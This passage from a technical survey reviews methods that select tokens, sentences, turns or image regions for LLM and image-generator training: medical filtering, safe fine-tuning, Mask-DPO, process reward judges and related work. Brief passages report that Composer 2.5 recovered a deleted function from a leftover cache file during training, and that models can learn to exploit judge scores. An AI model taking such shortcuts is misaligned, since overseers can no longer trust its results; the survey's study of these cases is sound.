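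Masking acts directly on the loss, so measuring loss alone could overstate its effect, and Rathi and Radford also asked the largest models questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, token filtering cut the correctness of answers at least tenfold, as judged by Claude. A model trained with masking blamed botulism on bullying and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it associated both with temperatures below 0°C, evidently because it had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one.

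Scores on biology, a subject close to medicine, fell slightly, but scores in other sciences and outside science did not. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that reduced medical performance equally, masking tokens lowered biology scores less than dropping documents did. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were labeled medical, so the other half were wrongly discarded.

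Medical text teaches some biology, so even a filter that made no errors would probably cause some of the loss in biology. A better test for false rejections might be performance on subjects that Rathi and Radford deliberately kept although they share much of medicine's vocabulary, such as psychiatry, public health, and pregnancy. The paper has no separate scores for these.

The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A simple classifier applied to their internal representations separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as it did for an unfiltered model. But in the smallest models, token filtering made it much harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. The models seem to represent medicine as a single unfamiliar subject, which helps a developer who wants the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the removal model refused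 health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

### Random noise and concentrated errors

To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped its labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the noisy labels. Even a little noise made the filter much less effective. This is an exception, since random errors usually do less harm than systematic ones. The filter is meant to keep the model from learning any medicine, and tokens missed at random give it some training in every branch of the field.

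This test doesn't show what happens when the classifier's errors are concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of medical tokens. If the misses are random, about 95% of the tokens in every specialty are masked. If they are all in pharmacology, the model may learn pharmacology almost as if there were no filter, even though its average loss on medical text still looks high. Concentrated misses are much worse for a developer trying to keep a model from learning one dangerous technique.

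Two other tests used labels with systematic errors:

- *Coarse labels.* A language model labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token inherited the label, so ordinary words in a medical article counted as medical. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse, and so were the filters built from them, although the difference grew with model size.
- *Labels from a weaker classifier.* A classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for one built on a 224-million-parameter model. At the token level the stronger classifier outperformed the weaker one that had taught it. At the document level it did worse.

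So a classifier can avoid copying mistakes in its labels when other examples correct them. For example, the word "table" may be labeled medical in an article about surgery, but it also appears with the right label in thousands of articles about furniture. Neither test covered the case where every example about a subject, such as pharmacology, is mislabeled, which would leave the classifier with nothing to learn the right label from.

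Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it flags more tokens. An aggressive filter removes a larger share of the medical text than of other text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains, though its loss on non-medical text is higher. A lower threshold would help with borderline tokens, but not with unwanted tokens that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless.

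### Masking tokens to keep a model safe

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its habit of refusing harmful requests, even if the data look innocent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, use two frozen reference models to find the tokens responsible. They fine-tune one copy of the chat model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, and score each token in the company's data:

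score = loss under the useful model − loss under the harmful model

This score has the same form as excess loss, except that neither model changes during the run. Suppose an answer to a request for help with a crime begins with "Sure". If the loss on that word is 4.0 under the useful model and 0.5 under the harmful one, its score is 3.5. If a word in a recipe has losses of 1.0 and 2.0, its score is −1.0. Li and colleagues rank all the tokens in the dataset together and mask the 10% with the highest scores.

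The test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. The table gives win rates, the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o rated a model's answer above the answer from a model trained on every token. A score of 50 means no difference. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples.

| Training data | Safety, Anthropic test | Safety, HEx-PHI test | Usefulness |
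|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 |
| Examples dropped by SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| Top-scoring 10% of tokens masked | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |

The random mask's score of 65.0 on HEx-PHI is odd, because masking at random should barely affect safety. (With a Llama 2 model it scored 49.2.) Smaller differences on that test therefore mean little, but the targeted mask's gain is large on both tests. That gain is measured against a model that has just trained on 22,000 harmful examples, so a win rate of 87.5 doesn't mean that the model refuses 87.5% of harmful requests.

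The mask also protected the model from false information in the harmful data. Fine-tuning on all tokens cut the TruthfulQA score from 47.1 to 15.9, but with the mask it fell only to 45.8. When Li and colleagues used a dataset with no openly harmful examples, the benefit was much smaller. The win rate on HEx-PHI was 55.8, about the same as SEAL's 55.6. The method seems to be best at recognising text that resembles the harmful set.

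The method also depends heavily on the quality of the selector. Li and colleagues trained the harmful reference on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 examples, using a Llama 2 model. Safety win rates on HEx-PHI were about 70%, 56% and 44% respectively, so the selector trained on 500 examples left the model less safe than no selector. One possible reason is that a barely trained harmful model still resembles the original safe one and predicts refusals well, in which case the score would mark refusals for masking.

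Li and colleagues fixed this too, by adding the examples containing the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful training set and retraining the reference. After two rounds, all three versions reached about 74. The fix presumably works only if the company's data contain enough harmful text for the reference to find. The initial harmful set covered crime, violence, abuse and offensive requests, while HEx-PHI covers 11 categories, so the reference may never have learned to recognise some of them.

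### Why a perfect mask can fail

A mask can fail even when the selector makes no mistakes. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that each token has two roles in training. The model learns to predict the token (its *target role*) and to use it to predict what follows (its *context role*). Masking the loss affects only the target role.

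To separate a token's role as a prediction target from its role as context, Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in their training text. Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words that a small language model chose after seeing only the preceding text. For example, in "He poured the milk into a cup and stirred it with a teaspoon," changing "cup" to "bucket" keeps the beginning plausible but makes "teaspoon" harder to predict. The researchers could use a wrong word as a target, as context or as both, and they measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text.

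Plausible errors did less damage than random ones when the model was trained to predict them, but more when they appeared as context. This held for three families of models and a range of sizes. A model can probably learn to ignore a random word because the word is obviously out of place, whereas a plausible wrong word misleads it about what comes next. Fluent machine-written text can cause a similar problem. When a model wrote 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, always choosing the most likely next token, the first human token afterwards was harder to predict than after 32 random tokens.

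Yuan and colleagues then gave the training software the exact position of every plausible replacement, as a perfect selector would. They tried two remedies:

- *Masking* removed the loss on each wrong word. It recovered −13% of the damage on GPT-2 and −0.3% on SmolLM2, another small language model, which means that it made the first slightly worse and did nothing for the second.
- *Flagging* kept the loss but added a learned signal to the wrong word's input, which told the model that the word was unreliable when it made later predictions. This recovered 39% and 41%.

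Flags at random positions recovered nothing, so the benefit came from knowing where the errors were. The mask was based on the same information, but it removed the errors only as prediction targets and left them in the context. It also removed about a tenth of all targets, which may explain why it did slight harm. The researchers tested both remedies only on plausible errors, which do more damage as context than as targets. A mask might work better against random errors, which do more damage as targets.

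The main options differ in which role they affect:

| Treatment | Does the model learn to produce the unwanted text? | Do later predictions read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | Yes |
| Removal | No | No, they read a placeholder |
| Flagging | Yes | Yes, with a warning |
| Down-weighting | Yes, more slowly | Yes |
| Rewriting | No, it learns the new version | No, they read the new version |

The two roles probably help explain why removal was harder to undo than masking in Rathi and Radford's experiments. They fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until each caught up with an unfiltered model. A model treated with an existing unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training, caught up fastest. The masked model needed about 3 times as much text, and the removal model about 13 times as much. The masked model had not been trained to predict medical tokens, but it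 had been trained to use them as context for predicting other tokens.

### Masking, down-weighting and rewriting

A mask should work better when the problem is that the model produces a certain kind of sentence. Liu, He and colleagues studied such a case in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (November 2026). Developers often give an agent written instructions, called a skill, while it completes practice tasks. They then remove the skill and fine-tune the agent on its successful attempts, so that it learns to work without the instructions. But the attempts contain remarks such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it", so the agent learns to cite guidance it no longer has. After this training, 12% to 46% of test runs contained such a reference.

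On 1,000 household tasks, asking the agent not to mention the skill raised the share of runs with these references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the agent began to cite that instruction.

Liu and colleagues instead trained a detector to find the sentences, using labels from a larger model. The detector measures how much the skill's presence raises the probability the agent's own model assigns to each sentence. That measure isn't enough by itself, because a skill also makes sensible plans more likely, so the detector also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence's meaning. Searching for words such as "guide" and "instructions" was much less accurate, with an F1 score of 6% on shopping tasks, compared with 86% for the detector.

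They compared several treatments. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on WebShop, a simulated online store:

| Treatment of the selected sentences | Test runs citing missing guidance | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| Masked | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| Rewritten | 13.2% | 37.4% |
| Down-weighted | 28.4% | 40.2% |
| Random sentences masked instead | 49.4% | 36.0% |

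The mask covered only 1.2% of the tokens. A random mask of about the same size did not help, so the improvement came from choosing the right sentences. Down-weighting the selected sentences left them with at least a quarter of their weight, so the model kept learning to write them.

Masking had a large advantage over rewriting only in this setting. In the other five combinations of model and task, rewriting left fewer references than masking in three, the same number in one and slightly more in one. Rewriting also requires a larger model to write the new sentences, whereas masking requires only the detector. Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

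The detector's false rejections seem to have done little harm. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, only 54% of the sentences it selected for the smaller model were real references to missing guidance. That model still solved 16.75% of the puzzles when trained with the mask, compared with 13.25% without it. The mask covered less than 0.1% of the tokens and none of the agent's actions, so it removed little useful training data.

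Missed sentences were more of a problem. With the 9-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles, the detector found only 70% of the references, and 10.25% of test runs still cited missing guidance after masking, the highest such rate in any of the six main settings. Explicit claims, such as "the instructions say", fell from 34.75% of runs to 3.50%. Runs that only named a strategy from the missing skill rose from 2.50% to 6.25%, probably because many earlier runs had contained both and counted as explicit claims. Rewriting the sentences that the larger model had flagged in a full audit left a similar pattern, with explicit claims in 0.25% of runs and only strategy names in 4.50%. The larger model had also labelled the detector's training data, so both may have missed the same sentences.

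## Judges that select sentences, turns and reasoning steps

Judging whether a sentence is true or a reasoning step is sound is much harder than detecting references to missing instructions. A detector of such references only has to recognise a habit of phrasing, whereas a mistake can read exactly like the correct version. Developers still use judges for this because a long answer or an agent's run usually mixes good and bad parts, and a single score for the whole can't separate them.

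### True and false sentences in one answer

DPO treats each answer as a whole, so if the better one contains eight true sentences and two false ones, the model learns all ten. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use a judge to restrict the training to the right sentences:

1. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes several answers to each question.
2. A frozen checker called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence true or false.
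3. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one.
4. Training pushes up the true sentences in the preferred answer and pushes down the false sentences in the rejected answer. It ignores the rest.

The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (U − D))

U is the sum of log(model's probability / frozen starting model's probability) over the sentences labelled true in the preferred answer. D is the same sum over the sentences labelled false in the rejected answer. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula but sums over every sentence in each answer.

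Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 others about different topics. They graded the answers with ANAH-v2 and with FactScore, a separate tool that counts correct and incorrect facts.

| Model | True, according to ANAH-v2 | True, according to FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

The mask adds 9.1 points on ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 on FactScore. ANAH-v2 also labelled the training sentences, so a model could score well on it by learning to write what ANAH-v2 accepts, whether or not the sentences are true. FactScore is the better guide here, and it still shows a gain from the mask.

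On a separate set of biographies, FactScore rose from 30.29% to 39.39%, close to the 40.47% of a Llama model almost nine times larger. Part of the gain came from stating fewer facts. Wrong facts fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24, but correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16.

### When the checker passes a false sentence

The checker's label determines what happens to each sentence:

| Sentence | Checker's label | In the preferred answer | In the rejected answer |
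|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Pushed up | Ignored |
| True | False | Ignored | Pushed down |
| False | True | Pushed up | Ignored |
| False | False | Ignored | Pushed down |

Suppose the checker always accepts a particular false claim. Ordinary DPO would make the claim more likely when it appeared in a preferred answer and less likely when it appeared in a rejected one, so the two effects would partly cancel. Mask-DPO never makes it less likely. The claim also raises its answer's share of sentences marked true, which makes that answer more likely to be preferred. The mask therefore improves the average answer but makes the checker's consistent errors more harmful. Similarly, if the checker always rejects a true claim, training can only make that claim less likely.

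The effects may reach beyond the topics in the training data. Gu and colleagues found that training on 2,682 questions gave a score of 69.03% when each question covered a different topic, and 65.04% when there were three questions on each of 894 topics. Training on topics that the model represents as similar to the test topics gave 73.43%, compared with 68.94% for dissimilar ones. If correct labels on one topic improve results on similar topics, wrong labels could well harm them too, but Gu and colleagues didn't train on wrong labels.

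One precaution is to use two checkers and ignore cases where they disagree. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that describe images. Two object detectors search the image for each object a sentence mentions, and the method labels the object real if both find it and invented if neither does. This worked better than using a single detector, though a real object that both detectors miss is still labeled invented.

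When Mask-DPO ignores a false sentence in a preferred answer, the sentence stays in the text, so the model is trained to write true sentences after false ones. Peng and colleagues instead compare two candidate sentences that follow the same opening, and they build that opening only from sentences that passed the check. They had found that removing an invented object from the second sentence of a description made further inventions less likely, so building the opening this way probably helps. Their method cut invented objects by about 92% on one benchmark and 65% on another.

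### Turns that raise an error message

Software agents receive error messages for some of their mistakes, so a developer can find those mistakes without a judge. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 18,000 runs in which a larger model tried to fix software bugs. Even the successful runs contained failed commands, so they used text patterns to find error messages in the terminal output and masked the turn that caused each one. The failed turn stays in the context and the next turn keeps its full weight, so the model learns to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. They did not mask turns whose errors came from running tests or reproducing a bug, because those errors are often intended.

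On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from GitHub, the mask raised the share solved from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion one. Without another of the paper's techniques, which orders the training data from short runs to long, the gains were 2.4 and 3.0 points. Any one of these differences could be luck, since two points is ten bugs, but the score was higher with the mask in all four comparisons. The paper's comparison doesn't include a random mask, which would have shown how much the choice of turns mattered.

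A rule like this catches only errors that produce a message. If the agent edits the wrong file, the terminal reports success and the turn keeps its full weight. Tao and colleagues tracked their model's failures during training and found that, by the later stages, most came from editing the wrong place or writing an incorrect fix, errors that largely produce no message. The researchers argue that the mask reduces these errors too, but their breakdown doesn't compare models trained with and without it.

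However, silent errors in the training data may not do much harm. Tao and colleagues added 4,000 runs in which the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug. The share of bugs solved rose from 41.0% to 42.2%, even though the rule would presumably have left most of the faulty edits in the loss. The model evidently gained more from the examples of finding the right file than it lost from the bad edits.

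### A hint at one turn

In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a method that teaches the model what it should have done in a bad turn, which masking the turn doesn't do. Composer 2.5 is the model behind Cursor's coding tool.

Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist once in a run with hundreds of tool calls. It gets an error message and carries on, and the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint into the context at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and recomputes the model's probabilities. With the hint, the probability of calling the missing tool might fall from 70% to 5%. Training then moves the model's unhinted probabilities towards the hinted ones, for that turn only. The usual reward still applies to the whole run.

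The teacher is the model being trained, with extra text in its context, so the selection consists of choosing the turn and the hint. This makes the method more flexible than searching for error messages. Cursor also used it on coding style and on how the model communicates, where lapses raise no error. The announcement includes no comparison of results with and without the hints, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

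The limitation is that someone has to think of the behaviour first. In the same training run, Composer had to rewrite a function that Cursor had deleted from a codebase, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor discovered this through monitoring, and probably no one would have prepared a hint against it.

Hints can also do damage when training applies them throughout a run. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair C and C++ code that wouldn't compile. They tried two forms of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own hinted predictions, and used those predictions at every token. The hinted model wrote the practice runs in one form, while in the other the unhinted model wrote them and the hinted model scored them. Both forms and a baseline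 that learned from rewards alone started from the same partly trained model. The figures are approximate.

| Training | Correct repairs | Successful text edits | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 48% | 81% | 21 |
| Hinted model writes the runs | 35% | 76% | 12 |
| Hinted model scores the runs | 36% | 60% | 23 |

The first form taught the model to declare itself finished too early. The second made its predictions extremely narrow and its edits less reliable. Li and colleagues explain that whether a repair succeeds depends on a few decisions, such as which line to edit and when to stop, while most tokens are file paths, formatting and commentary. A signal spread over every token mostly trains the model on those less important tokens.

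This fits Cursor's decision to train on one turn at a time, but doesn't test it directly. Li and colleagues summed the disagreement with the hinted model over the whole run and subtracted the total from the reward, so the length of a run affected its reward. Cursor used a separate loss instead.

### Skills that the remaining tokens don't require

Masking the text that tools return is meant to keep an agent from learning to make up search results, and the Search-R1 and ZeroSearch experiments found that such masks help. But Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACC* that ordinary fine-tuning with this mask gives the model little practice at combining information from different turns. Suppose an agent reads one page at turn 2 and another at turn 9, and the answer depends on both. The loss covers only the agent's own words, most of which go toward choosing the next action, and that choice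 depends mainly on the latest result. Only the final answer requires the agent to combine the two pages.

One study used 3,369 search runs to compare two kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the tool outputs masked, lowered a Qwen3 model's score from 50.2 to 42.2 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can keep track of similar items in a long conversation. The other method merged each run into one long document, with the question, the pages the agent had read and some irrelevant search results in shuffled order. The model then had to reason its way to the answer without tools. This raised the score to 58.3, and adding runs from software and database agents raised it to 68.3.

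The merged documents also came with new reasoning written by a stronger model, which may account for some of the gain. On GraphWalks, which asks a model to follow links through a large network, training on the merged search runs lowered the score from 69.9 to 44.8, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.9. Only training on the mixture or the database runs raised it. The evidence for a gap therefore comes mainly from MRCR.

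The merged version also excludes the tool outputs from the loss, so the model trains only on its reasoning and answer, but these now depend on evidence from the whole document. Even a mask that correctly includes or excludes every token can fail to teach a skill if the model can predict the remaining tokens without it.

### Process reward models

In math, judges usually score individual reasoning steps. A process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, and its score for each new step is typically the probability that the step is correct. Developers train it on solutions with a label for every step. A common source is PRM800K, which was labelled by people.

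The scores can enter an update in several ways:

- *As one reward.* The developer multiplies the step scores together, or takes the lowest, and GRPO treats the result as the reward for the whole answer. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95.
- *As advantages.* Each step gets its own advantage, so training can push one step up and another down within the same answer.
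- *As loss weights.* The final result determines whether the answer goes up or down, and the step scores determine how strongly each step moves.

All of these depend on accurate scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these judges approve far too much, and traces this partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a wrong solution often contains many good steps. The standard method trains the judge to answer a separate yes-or-no question about each step, so a judge that leans towards "yes" is usually right.

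| Judge | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.36% | 30.66% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29% | 50.89% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25% | 73.92% |

GenPRM errs in the other direction, so the bias isn't universal.

Suppose Qwen-PRM-7B scores a ten-step solution with two wrong steps. On average, it accepts 1.4 of the wrong steps and flags 0.4 of the eight correct ones. It therefore judges about 82% of the steps correctly, while a judge that approved everything would get 80%. More than a third of the steps it flags are correct.

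The errors accumulate when a developer combines the scores. Suppose a solution passes only if the judge approves every step, and the errors are independent. A fully correct ten-step solution passes 62% of the time, because each step has a 4.64% chance of being falsely rejected. One with two wrong steps passes 33% of the time. That second figure would be higher if both wrong steps involved the same misunderstood rule, because the judge would probably miss both or neither.

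### Are false acceptances worse?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances do much more damage than false rejections, and they prove it for a simple case. A model writes N answers to a question, and the developer picks one that the judge approves. Let p be the share of answers that are right and α the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. If the judge approves every right answer, then for large N the chance of picking a right one approaches

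p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With p at 0.2 and α at 0.69, the chance is 27%, however many answers the model writes. If the judge instead rejects some right answers but never approves a wrong one, the chance approaches 100% as the model writes more answers, because the judge eventually approves a right one.

The proof assumes that the judge sometimes approves a right answer. If the judge rejects every right answer to one kind of question, generating more answers doesn't help. The argument also doesn't fully apply when the model trains on the judge's decisions. A false rejection may only slow down a search, but in GRPO it makes the model less likely to give a correct answer. So false acceptances are the bigger worry when a judge picks from many samples, but systematic false rejections can be just as serious in training.

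### Training the judge on comparisons

Their remedy, PRISM, retrains the judge in three ways:

1. It learns from pairs. Each pair has a correct and a wrong next step for the same partial solution, and the loss is −log σ(score of the correct step − score of the wrong step). Every comparison contains one of each, so the judge gains nothing by approving both.
2. It sees more difficult wrong steps. The method takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as the next one. In a quadratic equation, for example, stating the final root before simplifying may be true but comes too early. This increases the data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels.
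3. It starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones, where the gap between the two scores is smaller.

A drawback of the third part is that PRISM discards pairs that the judge ranks in the wrong order, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from reliably. Those pairs are the most likely to reveal the judge's blind spots, so PRISM may help more with uncertain verdicts than with confidently wrong ones.

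Applied to Qwen-PRM-7B, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps credited from 69.3% to 47.1%. The share of correct steps recognised fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. In the ten-step solution, the judge would now credit 0.9 wrong steps and flag 1.0 correct ones, so the total number of errors rises slightly. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the developer uses the scores. Under the rule that every step must pass, and again assuming independent errors:

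| Judge | Correct solution passes | Solution with two wrong steps passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 33% |
| PRISM | 26% | 7% |

The retrained judge passes far fewer solutions, but a correct one is now about 3.4 times as likely to pass as the flawed one, up from 1.9 times.

Agrawal and colleagues then used each judge as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the model scored 42.53% with PRISM and 31.16% with the original judge. With PRISM, it also scored 6.0 points higher on AMC, a set of competition problems, and 1.6 points higher on MATH-500, but about a point or less lower on two other tests. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the same baseline scores for the original judge, but a model trained with no step judge, only a check of the final answer, scored 71.11% on GSM8K, well above the result with either judge.

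### Using the judge only when the answer check is silent

A program can check the final answer to most math problems, and it makes far fewer errors than a step judge. But it provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because the advantages are then all zero. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every answer in the group wrong on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those in a harder set.

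VeriGate uses the step judge's scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, ordinary GRPO applies, and if every answer is right, the scores aren't needed. When every answer is wrong, each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that answer. To get the step's advantage, VeriGate subtracts the average value of all steps in the group, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those values.

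In this example, a group contains two wrong answers with three steps each. Answer A goes wrong at its third step and answer B at its second, so accurate scores would be 1, 1, 0 for A and 1, 0, 0 for B. The last column shows what happens if the judge wrongly credits A's third step.

| Step | Actually | Advantage with accurate scores | Advantage after one false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | Correct | +1.79 | +1.72 |
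| A, second | Correct | +0.45 | +0.78 |
| A, third | Wrong | −0.89 | −0.16 |
| B, first | Correct | +0.45 | −0.16 |
| B, second | Wrong | −0.89 | −1.09 |
| B, third | Wrong | −0.89 | −1.09 |

The false acceptance removes most of the penalty on the wrong step. It also makes training discourage B's correct first step instead of reinforcing it, even though the judge scored that step correctly, because scores are compared within the group.

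These are averages over six math benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from the published scores:

| Training signal | Average |
|---|---|
| Final-answer check only | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores as the reward | 10.0 |
| The same, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| Step advantages on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the judge matters more than how its scores enter the update. Without a restriction, both uses of the step scores did worse than having no judge, in part because a model can learn to exploit the scores. Agrawal and colleagues describe VeriGate's improvement as about 20%, but this averages the relative gains on each benchmark, and most of it comes from AMC, where the score rose from 15.1 to 27.7. The average gain is 3.0 points, and it falls to 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. With that model, the unrestricted product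 of step scores lowered the score by only about one point, so the collapse in the table may be specific to small models.

VeriGate lets the judge influence training only on problems where every answer fails and no other signal is available. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases still affect training on these problems. They are also the hardest problems, and the paper's measurements show that the judge's scores match correctness much less well on hard problems than on easy ones.

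### Step scores as weights

Li and colleagues limit the judge differently, so that a wrong score can change how strongly the model learns from a step but not the direction. In their code-repair experiments, the final result alone determines whether training makes a run more or less likely. A large language model, Kimi-K2.5, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the step's training weight is its score divided by the run's average. If the average is 0.6, a step that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 1.5 and one that scores 0.3 gets 0.5. When training makes a run less likely, the weights are reversed, so the weaker step takes the larger penalty.

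Adding these weights raised correct repairs from 48% to 53% and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0. Kimi-K2.5 also decided which repairs counted as correct, so Li and colleagues had people check 400 of its verdicts, 360 of which they agreed with. In 24 of the 40 errors, the judge had accepted an incorrect repair, and 11 of those repairs hid the error message without fixing its cause. After correcting for the judge's error rates, the researchers estimated the gain at 6.2 points. They didn't check the step scores, which could be less accurate than the verdicts on whole repairs.

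### Credit from the judge's own gradients

Step scores are hard to get outside math and code. For medical advice or open-ended science questions, developers often have a judge that marks a response "true" or "false" on a criterion, such as whether it recommends seeing a doctor. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns that single verdict into a reward for each token.

After the judge reaches its verdict, the method computes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers the judge uses to represent the token. It multiplies each gradient by its embedding and adds up the products, which gives one number per token. This number estimates how much less probable the verdict would be if the token's embedding were all zeros. A softmax function converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and each token receives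 its share of the reward. This takes one backward pass through the judge, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training.

The shares measure each part's influence on the verdict, not its quality. If an answer has three parts with influences of 0, 2 and 0, their shares are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. This is the desired result if the middle part is sound advice. But if the middle part is a confident phrase such as "clinically proven" that tipped the verdict, it gets 79% of the reward whether or not it is true.

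Training credits each token with its own reward plus all later ones, so the three parts get 1.00, 0.89 and 0.11. Text before the persuasive phrase therefore shares its credit, while text after it gets almost none. Because every share is positive, even text that made a favourable verdict less likely earns a small reward.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 with Grad2Reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1 under the same three conditions. Replacing the small Qwen model's own judgement with that of a 30-billion-parameter model raised its score only to 45.9.

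The method's results depend on how it measures influence. Zhang and colleagues also tried shares based only on the size of the gradient, which ignores whether a token made the verdict more or less likely. This version scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, slightly below ordinary GRPO, so finer credit doesn't always improve results. Two other language models graded the main comparison between Grad2Reward and ordinary GRPO, and both preferred Grad2Reward. The trained model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of its own judge, although a phrase like "clinically proven" could influence all three judges.

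## Maps that direct training to regions of an image

Generated images also mix good and bad parts, so a selector for images weights regions. An image generator starts from random noise and, guided by a text prompt, removes it over 20 to 50 steps to produce a picture. Developers fine-tune it against a reward in two main ways. If the reward model is differentiable, they can compute how each pixel of the finished picture affects the score and follow that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters, as DRaFT does. Or they can use Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators and applies a picture's advantage to every denoising step and every part of the picture. In both cases, the reward is a single number for the whole picture. If a poster has a perfect title and a garbled subtitle and scores below its group's average, Flow-GRPO makes both the title and the subtitle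 less likely. DRaFT may change anything about the poster as long as the score rises.

### Holding the rest of the picture still

In *Focus-N-Fix* (2025), Xing, Saha and colleagues show how that freedom can go wrong. They used DRaFT to train a generator to produce fewer *artifacts* (visual flaws such as distorted fingers or garbled lettering). When prompted for a coffee mug, the trained generator left off the lettering instead of drawing it properly.

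Their own method adds a map of the flawed regions. Each update has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the original generator makes a picture from a prompt and some random noise.
2. A frozen selector marks the flawed regions of that picture, and the method enlarges the marks slightly.
3. The generator being trained makes its own picture from the same prompt and the same noise, so the two can be compared pixel by pixel.
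4. The update raises this objective:

reward of new picture − β × ‖(1 − M) × (original picture − new picture)‖

M is 1 in the marked regions and 0 elsewhere, so only changes outside the marks count. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The constant β sets the strength of this preservation constraint, and when β is zero, the method is plain DRaFT. The generator doesn't need the map after training.

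For artifacts, a model trained on human feedback supplies both the map and the reward. For sexual or violent content, Xing and colleagues mark the pixels that most affect an ordinary classifier's score. Their main tests covered artifacts and sexualised pictures produced from innocent prompts, such as a request for a statue of a mermaid. They also show some examples for violence and for pictures that don't match the prompt. Each main test used 100 prompts. For each prompt, 11 people compared pictures from the fine-tuned generator with those from the original, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

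| Flaw and method | Flaw reduced | Flaw worse | Other qualities worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised content, DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Sexualised content, Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Artifacts, DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Artifacts, Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |

For artifacts, the map barely raised the number of repairs but cut the collateral damage by more than two-thirds. The pictures also stayed closer to the originals, scoring 0.18 on a standard measure of visual difference, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.45 for DRaFT. The test used prompts on which the original generator had produced the flaw, so the table doesn't show how often either method spoils a picture that was already fine.

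### How the constraint protects a missed flaw

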